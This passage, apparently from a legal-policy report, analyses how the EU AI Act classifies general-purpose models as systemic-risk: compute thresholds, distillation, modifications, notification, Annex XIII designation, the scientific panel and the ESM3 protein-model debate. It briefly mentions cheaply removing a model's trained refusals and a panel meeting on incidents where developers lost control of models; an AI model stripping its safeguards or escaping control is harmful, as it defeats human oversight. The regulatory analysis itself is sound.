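The rule on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, matters more for which models end up in the class. Suppose a company has a large model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. The company uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. It then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens and 5 trillion others, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under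 the threshold, even though it learned from a model whose training compute was ten times the threshold. If the company published the 5 trillion tokens, it could also leave out the compute used to generate them. The Commission allows this because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a fair reason to exclude data that someone else made, but a company knows which data it made itself.

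The total also grows over time. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later does to it is part of the same model. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP therefore crosses the threshold if its provider uses another 2.1 × 10^24 on further training, even a year after release. Kimi K2 would cross only if Moonshot trained it further with more than twice the compute used in its original pre-training.

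This broad idea of a model can also give providers more time to comply. Those with models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, and the Commission applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company that keeps improving an old base model can therefore argue that the 2027 deadline covers the improved versions.

All of this rests on guidelines that do not bind providers or the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading, so a company that counts compute differently takes a risk.

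The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint. The AI Office did add questions and answers, which cover the compute thresholds and the position of companies that modify models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The July 2026 amendments did not change Articles 51 and 52, so the guidelines' account of them is still current.

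### The lower mark for general-purpose models

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models. A system that only plays chess would fall outside Chapter V however much compute was used to train it.

The European Commission uses a second, lower threshold to identify general-purpose models. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this level because recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general, and training a model of that size takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's annex gives eight unnamed examples, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

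The April 2025 draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it because universities and non-profits had trained the smallest models behind the draft figure purely for research.

Unlike the presumption in Article 51(2), this threshold has no basis in the Act's articles, and the guidelines call it "indicative". A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The threshold also uses a narrower measure of compute, which includes only the operations that directly update the model's parameters and excludes the generation of synthetic data.

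### When a company modifies someone else's model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the resulting model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission set this threshold because the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Thousands of companies train existing models further on their own data. If each became the provider of a new general-purpose model, a small firm adapting Llama 3.1 405B for legal work would have the same duties as Meta.

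A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. For Kimi K2, a third is about 10^24 FLOP. If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

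The consequences of passing the one-third mark depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the company's duties cover only the changes, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The company must document what it changed and which new data it used. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties.

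The Commission admits that few modifications are likely to be this large at present, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule is based on the idea that the original provider can foresee the effects of small changes and address them in its own risk assessment, but cannot foresee the effects of very large ones. It is doubtful that providers can do this for one important kind of small change, the removal of a model's trained refusals. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model, and the rule puts no duty on the person who does it.

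The indicative rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company does not become the provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company did not carry out the modification. Under the indicative rule, nobody has to notify the Commission. This can happen only when the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could still argue that the change was significant enough to make the second company responsible.

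A company can become the provider of a systemic-risk model without training anything. This applies when a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model on the EU market, and another company builds that model into a product it sells there. The guidelines then treat the second company as the model's provider, so it would have to give an account of training runs it had no part in.

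### What open release changes

Releasing a model's weights does not affect whether it meets the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has the same training compute whether Meta publishes the weights or keeps them private. The Article 55 duties apply in full to open systemic-risk models.

Providers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt from Article 53's documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals very little about the data used to train it.

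The European Commission has set strict conditions for this exemption. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model free of charge. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies to get extra permission once they have more than a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Many models that people call "open source" may therefore not qualify. A licence may still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

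When an open model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP, its developer therefore loses the exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties at the same time. Some of those duties are harder to meet with open weights, since a provider cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

### Notification and the right to object

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the test or the provider learns that it will.

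The second half of that rule moves the deadline months earlier. Companies reserve chips and plan budgets long before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notice period begins then, and the Commission may learn of a model before it has been trained. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as it works on the model.

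The notification contains the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the provider worked it out. Providers send it through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

With its notification, a provider may argue under Article 52(2) that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Suppose a European company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026. Its most promising argument is that the model will not have high-impact capabilities. The standard for those capabilities rises as the best models improve, and the company can point out that xAI used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 38 times as much, for Grok-3 in early 2025. The guidelines support this kind of argument because the European Commission will consider how far a model exceeds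 the threshold and its actual or forecast benchmark scores.

A company that wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should supply benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details of the model's design, data and training methods.

A provider could instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This argument seems unlikely to work. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because the model still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. A provider with very few customers might argue that its model lacks reach, but the definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm to health, security or rights, which a few users could cause.

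Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft of the decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The two possible outcomes are not symmetrical:

- **The Commission rejects the arguments.** The model is in the class, and has been since it first met the test. Objecting does not suspend any duties, so a company that waited for the answer before starting its risk assessment is already in breach.
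- **The Commission accepts the arguments.** The systemic-risk duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also still designate the model.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so the company in the example might have to evaluate its model, secure it and report incidents for months before the Commission accepts its objection. Having to comply in the meantime makes an objection less useful to a small developer, but it also removes any incentive to file weak arguments just to gain time.

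If a provider fails to notify the Commission that its model meets the test, the Commission can fine the provider for that failure and can designate the model as systemic-risk once it finds out. The provider's duties again apply from the moment the model met the test.

### Numbers that come from the providers

The procedure starts with the provider's estimate of training compute. The provider may use any method that, in its own "best judgement", gives a result accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 would meet this standard even if the true total were 10.4 × 10^24, and a provider with that estimate would not have to notify anyone.

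Small differences in assumptions can decide whether a model is counted in the systemic-risk class. A training run on 10,000 H100 chips for 25 days uses 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips achieve 50% of their peak speed, which puts the model in the class. If they achieve 40%, the total is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the model is out. The company's logs show the real percentage, but outsiders normally do not have access to them.

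Outsiders can check the training compute arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 because the developers published the parameter and token counts. The developers of the leading closed models generally keep these numbers secret, so Epoch AI estimates their training compute indirectly. For several models, it bases the estimate on how much compute other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on comments from Anthropic suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

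Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. If its estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus is too high by the average factor, that model is below the threshold too. The method can show that a model is far over the threshold, but it is too imprecise for a regulator to contradict a provider whose model is close to it.

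This weakness matters most near the threshold. A company that has used 10^26 FLOP could not hide it with a generous assumption about chip speeds, and would gain little by trying, because its model would clearly be among the best. The AI Office can check a company's estimate against the model's technical documentation, which must cover training time and computing resources. Some outside groups also want independent verification of compute.

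The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, so the office evidently had some idea of which providers these were.

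### How many models are above the threshold

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The most detailed public count from outside the Commission is Epoch AI's, from mid-2025. Epoch AI identified 33 models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but that it could not rule out.

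Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models on its list. It calls ten others speculative, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and includes them largely because of their performance and the hardware their developers own. The list also contains three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo). Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions of the same base model separately, which is close to the Commission's approach.

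The 33 models come from 12 developers, including Huawei, ByteDance and a unit of the Saudi oil company Aramco. The chairs of the code's safety and security chapter had 5 to 15 providers in mind, so 12 is within their range, though some of these developers may not offer their models in the EU.

The number must be considerably higher now. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Epoch AI extrapolated from the trend and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

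## How the Commission can designate a particular model

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act lets the Commission decide that a particular model belongs in the systemic-risk class even if it falls below the compute threshold. The Commission can use this power for a model that becomes very capable with little training, or a modest model that a large share of Europe's companies use every day. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

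The Commission has to find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The word "or" leaves room for designating a model that is behind the frontier but very widely used. Recital 111 supports this reading, because it treats a significant impact on the market "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the recital is also based on the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a provider designated for reach alone could use it to contest the designation. Even if the provider lost, it would have to assess only systemic risks as Article 3(65) defines them, which reopens the dispute over the word "specific".

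Article 52 gives the Commission two powers to designate a model. Under Article 52(1), it can designate a model that the provider should have notified it about but didn't. Under Article 52(4), it can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate models, including those whose providers had nothing to notify. For those models, the decision itself puts the model in the systemic-risk class, so the natural reading is that the provider's extra duties start then and that there was no earlier breach.

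### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

| Criterion | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The count itself | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Token counts, records of how the data was selected | The developer |
| (c) Training compute | Operations, or estimated cost, time or energy | The developer and its computing supplier |
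| (d) Input and output modalities | Documentation, or simply using the model | Mostly anyone with access |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Test results | The developer, outside evaluators, the AI Office |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | Number of registered business users | Whoever hosts the model |
| (g) Registered end-users | Number of accounts | Whoever hosts the model |

**The number of parameters** is the easiest figure to obtain and one of the least informative. Kimi K2, for example, has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took far less compute to train. The Annex does not specify whether to count all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each token, and a provider would naturally argue for the smaller number.

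The Annex suggests measuring the size of a data set in tokens but offers no measure of its quality. Size and quality can support opposite conclusions about a model, because careful selection lets a developer get a strong model from a smaller data set. Outsiders can learn something about the sources from the public training summary, but the records of what the developer kept and discarded are not public.

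The compute criterion matters for models below 10^25 FLOP, because models above that threshold are already presumed to be in the systemic-risk class. The Annex accepts the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training as substitutes for a count of operations. This helps outside researchers, who can sometimes estimate a training budget from a company's public statements. The energy figure may be less useful than the drafters expected, because the code's documentation form lets some providers omit it.

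The Annex's criteria include a model's input and output modalities, such as text-to-text, text-to-image and multimodal, and specific types of input or output, such as biological sequences. The Annex also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", which suggests that the Commission should compare an image model with the best image models rather than the best chatbots. However, the Act does not set any such thresholds.

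The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations covers how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. Outside groups can contribute most to this criterion because they can run tests themselves. Autonomy and tool access are hard to judge for the model alone, because the same model may be able to run code and browse the web in one product and only answer questions in another.

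This criterion refers to evaluations of capabilities, so poor safety results do not fit neatly into it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining a capability trigger with a safety benchmark to assess possible harm more fully. It is one of six studies by outside experts in a collection that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, published to inform the application of Chapter V. The study describes safety benchmarks as still in development, which is a reason for the Commission to use them only as supporting evidence.

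Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. That is a low threshold in a market with tens of millions of businesses. The presumption is much weaker than the one for compute. A model above the compute threshold enters the class without any decision, while a model with 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria and stays outside the class unless the Commission designates it.

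The phrase "made available" could be too broad. A large cloud platform may have far more than 10,000 business customers in the EU, all of whom can choose any model in its catalogue. Read literally, the Annex would presume that a model has a high impact on the market even if hardly anyone has tried it. The Commission could avoid this by counting only businesses that use the model, which is close to what another study in the collection proposes.

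*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It proposes counting the registered users who send the model more than *N* requests in a period *T*, such as a month, and leaves *N* and *T* for the authority to set. Where a website does not require an account, it proposes counting IP addresses.

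Users are harder to count when other companies build on a model. If a start-up pays for access to a model and uses it to run an app with two million users, the company selling the access sees only one customer. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that the start-up also report its users, and that the authority add up the reports for each model. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

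Their proposal depends on companies reporting these numbers, because they found no good substitute. Downloads, search volume and news coverage measure popularity, not how many people in the EU use a particular model in a given month. Surveys don't work either, because people know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answers them. An outside group can therefore show that a model is probably popular, but it can't prove how many people use it.

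The Commission may also find it hard to count a model's users. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand information from providers of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq. But if a developer has released a model's weights, dozens of hosting companies may each know part of the user count, and the developer may know none of it. Those companies are not necessarily "providers" under the Act, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows anyone to require them to report their user numbers.

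The last criterion, the number of end-users, has no threshold. Companies already count users of popular chatbots under another law, the Digital Services Act. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT search, about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act based on that figure. That designation applies to a service and does not place any of OpenAI's models in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The figure also covers every model that answered the searches, so it would need to be broken down by model before it could count as evidence about any one of them.

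The last two criteria matter most to rights groups, since they could lead the Commission to designate a model whose main danger is large-scale bias. Röttger and colleagues argue that a slight political or cultural slant matters little in one conversation but can shift public opinion across millions of them. They think such risks are almost certainly materialising already, though they are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities. They also say that a test based on reach alone would burden more companies, could draw attention away from the most capable models, and would require the regulator to have expertise in two quite different kinds of risk.

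### Contesting a decision without weights

Annex XIII lists the criteria but gives none of them a weight or a passing score, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". A provider therefore cannot defeat a designation by showing that its model falls short on one criterion, or even most of them.

Suppose the Commission designates a model with 30 billion parameters and 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute because the model does very well on tests of autonomous hacking and has 12,000 business users in the EU. If the provider objects that the model is small and that its compute is well below the threshold, the Commission can agree with both points and still maintain its decision.

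The provider would do better to challenge the Commission's facts and reasoning. It could show that the hacking tests used tools its customers do not have, or that most of the 12,000 businesses opened an account and never came back. It could also argue that the Commission ignored a criterion, since the Annex requires the Commission to consider all seven. Or it could accept every finding but argue that together they do not make the model equivalent to the most advanced ones. On this route the Commission has to argue that the model poses systemic risk, whereas a provider whose model is above the compute threshold has to argue that it does not.

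Under general EU law, a company has about two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, and the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The EU courts check the facts, the procedure and the reasons given, but they usually leave the Commission wide discretion in complex technical assessments. That discretion is wider here because the designation criteria have no set weights. Without a formula to apply, the Commission must also explain how it got from the evidence to its conclusion.

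No court has yet ruled on how far this discretion goes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions on these models allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The first ruling on a provider's challenge to a designation would probably settle how to interpret several of them.

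Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model, so a civil society group cannot insist on a decision even if it has strong evidence on all seven criteria.

### Who sits on the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It has 60 members, the legal maximum, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, and the rest work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Eleven members come from other countries, including Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

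Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The rules do not require the same independence from the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. He was still on the panel's list of members in November. Holding both roles is a little uncomfortable because part of the panel's job is to warn the AI Office about things it has missed.

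The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as chair. Their nominee for vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, one of the safety organisations that worked on the code. Four of the thirteen experts who chaired the drafting of the code are also members: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard.

The European Commission's list of fields of expertise for the panel includes capability evaluation, cyber offence, misuse, emergent systemic risks and the measurement of compute, but not fundamental rights. However, the rules on selecting members mention rights and equality, and several members are lawyers or ethicists. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Its members would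 clearly have the expertise to assess a warning about loss of control, but a warning about discrimination might be less likely to persuade them.

### What happens when the panel raises an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class in Article 51. "Reason to suspect" is a modest standard that does not require the panel to prove its case.

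Article 52(4), on designation, mentions only alerts under ground (a), although ground (b) concerns whether a model belongs to the systemic-risk class. This looks like a drafting slip, because the European Commission's *Recital 163* gives both grounds as reasons for an alert and Article 51 refers to alerts without distinguishing between them. The omission matters little, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but a careful panel would cite both grounds.

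An alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It may include information that the panel has gathered itself. The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. **Preparing the alert.** Members can start work on an alert at any time without being asked. They do so unpaid, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.
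2. **Getting information from the provider.** The panel cannot question a company directly. An appointed rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain documents if at least a third of the members agree, which means 20 of the 60. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.
3. **Voting.** An alert needs a simple majority of all members, so at least 31 votes. Someone who does not vote therefore counts against it, unless the panel's rules of procedure treat silence as consent, which the regulation allows.
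4. **The AI Office's response.** The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider for measures. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. If it does act, it must first inform the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on the measures.

Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see documents obtained from a provider, so at least 28 other members would have to vote for an alert without having read the most important evidence for it. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it will make cautious experts hesitate, especially when the provider disputes what its documents mean.

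The two-week deadline starts only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The deadline applies only to the choice between investigating and closing the alert. The Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to designate the model. The AI Office must explain a refusal to obtain documents, but the regulation does not expressly require it to explain why it has closed an alert.

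### How an outside group can reach the panel

The regulation gives stakeholders one formal way to contribute, which is a hearing to gather evidence for an alert. The panel's chair may have the secretariat organise one if at least three members ask for it. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. An outside group cannot call a hearing itself, but it only needs to persuade three of the 60 experts to request one, and their names and biographies are public.

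A group can also write to panel members directly. An alert may contain information the panel has gathered on its own initiative, so nothing in the rules prevents a member from using a non-profit's dossier. The most useful dossier would probably follow the order of Annex XIII and include reproducible test results and an honest estimate of user numbers.

The official reporting tools are poorly suited to this purpose, and they send reports to the AI Office, not the panel. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it covers AI systems and excludes complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers those duties, but only companies that build on a model can use it. Neither tool suits the argument that a model should be in the systemic-risk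 class, because a provider outside the class has no Article 55 duties to breach. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people who work with a provider. They may know the training compute or user numbers that outsiders lack, so a group in contact with one of them could suggest using the tool.

An outside group has no right to a decision on its evidence. EU citizens who write to the Commission can expect a reply, but it may be only an acknowledgement. The panel does not have to consider what it receives, vote on it or explain why it took no action. It must publish its opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but the regulation does not clearly extend this duty to alerts. A group might therefore never learn that the panel had used its evidence.

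### Reassessment, and the missing list

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. For instance, most customers may have moved to a newer model, or the best models may have improved so much that this one is no longer equivalent to them. An argument that the original decision was wrong is not new, so the provider has to make it in court, and the deadline for doing so passes months before the provider can request a reassessment.

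The Commission must take a provider's request for reassessment into account, but it can decide not to reassess. If it does reassess and confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Leading developers now replace their models so often that many would retire a designated model before they could ask again. Article 52(5) gives the right to request reassessment only to providers whose models were designated under Article 52(4), not to those whose models were designated because they failed to notify the Commission.

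Article 52(6) requires a public list of systemic-risk models but sets no date for the first version. By early December 2026, the Commission had not published the list or announced any designation or qualified alert. Its statement at the start of enforcement mentioned the panel's first meeting and the new reporting tools, but no designated models. The panel's official page, updated on 5 November, reports the special meeting but no alert, though an unpublished alert may exist.

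It is not surprising that the Commission has designated no models so soon after enforcement began, but its failure to publish a list of systemic-risk models is harder to excuse. Models above the compute threshold belong on the list even without designation, and their providers have had duties since August 2025. Trade secrecy is a good reason to leave out a model that a company told the Commission about before training it, but a weak reason to leave out one that anyone can buy.

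A company that heavily modifies someone else's model also needs to know whether the original is in the class, because its own duties depend on it. Civil society groups need to know whether a provider has already notified the Commission about a model before they argue that the Commission should designate it.

### The argument over ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument so far for designating a particular model. ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives it part of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins for medicines and vaccines. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion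 parameters are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.

The researchers are worried about biological weapons. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can add up. If each of the seven steps had a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 70% would increase the overall chance to 3%.

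These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues call their own ratings subjective and acknowledge that obtaining materials and a laboratory remains a serious obstacle. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

The paper makes two good points about Annex XIII. The Annex lists biological sequences as a relevant type of input and output, so the legislators evidently had some biological capabilities in mind. ESM3 was also among the leading models in its field, which supports designation under the benchmarks criterion, especially if the Commission compares models within each modality. The paper offers no evidence on reach, but a model does not have to meet every criterion.

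Its case on compute is weaker than it appears. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the *smallest* version, which would be ten times the 10^23 mark the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. But the paper also puts that version's training data at 771 billion tokens, and the usual formula then gives

$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (771 \times 10^{9}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21}$$

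That is about a fifteenth of the general-purpose threshold. A model of this size would have needed about 127 trillion tokens to reach the paper's figure. The figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which would then be above the general-purpose threshold and at about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The larger version therefore has the better case on compute, but it is behind a safety filter, and the version that anyone can download looks too small.

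The bigger obstacle to designating ESM3 arises before the Commission reaches the Annex XIII criteria, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these requires "significant generality". ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence, and annotate a protein's function. These are different tasks to a biologist, but they all concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough.

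The recitals give reasons both for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model. Its smallest version just passes the billion-parameter mark in recital 98. However, recital 99 lists text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible output and does not mention proteins.

The Commission's guidelines are less ambiguous. Their indicative test includes a language requirement on the grounds that no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. The guidelines also list a model trained specifically on weather patterns or "physical systems" as an example of one that is not general-purpose. ESM3 looks a lot like that example. Users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function, but it does not converse or write.

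The best reply is that the guidelines are not binding and themselves call for a case-by-case assessment. The Annex's mention of biological sequences also suggests that a biological model could qualify, but this is not decisive, because a general model that also reads and writes genetic sequences would fit the Annex. On the current text, the Commission could probably defend leaving ESM3 alone more easily than designating it.

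Qureshi and colleagues similarly conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, and they propose several remedies. The quickest is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate the model under Article 51(1)(b). They would prefer that the Commission also revise the guidelines, which it can do on its own. Legislators could also separate systemic risk from general purpose in the Act, or add biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

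The scientific panel could test the broader reading first. An alert must also concern a general-purpose model, but the panel needs only reason to suspect that ESM3 is one. The paper builds on earlier research that Cassidy Nelson, a member of the panel, did on the steps of a biological attack. A designation could affect how EvolutionaryScale releases its next model and who may use the larger versions, but it could not recall the copies of the small version that people have already downloaded.

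## Whether compute is the right test, and how it can be changed

Qureshi and colleagues had to rely on the Annex XIII criteria because ESM3 falls below the compute threshold. Other critics would rather revise the threshold. They say it misses strong models trained with little compute and covers a growing number of weaker ones trained with a lot. Defenders of the threshold concede much of this but doubt that any other single measure would work better before a model exists.

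### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which general-purpose models to examine more closely. They described it as an "initial filter" and an imperfect proxy for risk. The AI Act uses compute as more than a filter, because a provider whose model exceeds the threshold owes all the Article 55 duties at once unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise.

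Lennart Heim then worked with Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) on a second study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, which applies the argument to the Act. The Joint Research Centre published it in its collection of outside studies, but the editors state that the views are the experts' own.

The best argument for using compute as the test is that a company can estimate it before training starts. It can do so with high confidence in the last two weeks, once it has settled the model's design and committed the chips. It can't test the finished model until the training run ends, and a large run typically lasts two to six months.

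The calculation also takes little work. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the very long texts in part of the training, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference that Erben and colleagues put at about 6%. Regulators can check a company's figure by comparing an estimate based on the model's parameters with one based on the chips, since the two rarely differ by more than a factor of two.

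Because compute costs money, the threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 operations at roughly $7 million, well below the Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros. This discrepancy helps explain why they would not replace the compute threshold with a cost threshold. Nobody has settled whether the cost of a model includes salaries and failed experiments, and the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year.

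Compute is still linked to capability, but less closely than it was. As developers add parameters, data and compute, a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly, and lower error tends to go with better test scores. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability as developers get more of their gains from synthetic data and from reasoning at the time of use. They also say that the relationship between capability and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

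Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 as requiring a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to pose systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. If they are right, compute is evidence of capability, but capability alone is not enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

### Strong models for less compute

Better data and training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. For example, Epoch AI estimated from benchmark results that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B performed like a model trained with about twice its actual compute.

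Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as further examples. They believe that training compute is still growing faster than efficiency, but they are cautious because breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and most researchers can't afford experiments that measure efficiency at the scale of the leading models.

Distillation widens the gap, since the Commission's guidelines leave the larger model's training out of the smaller model's total.

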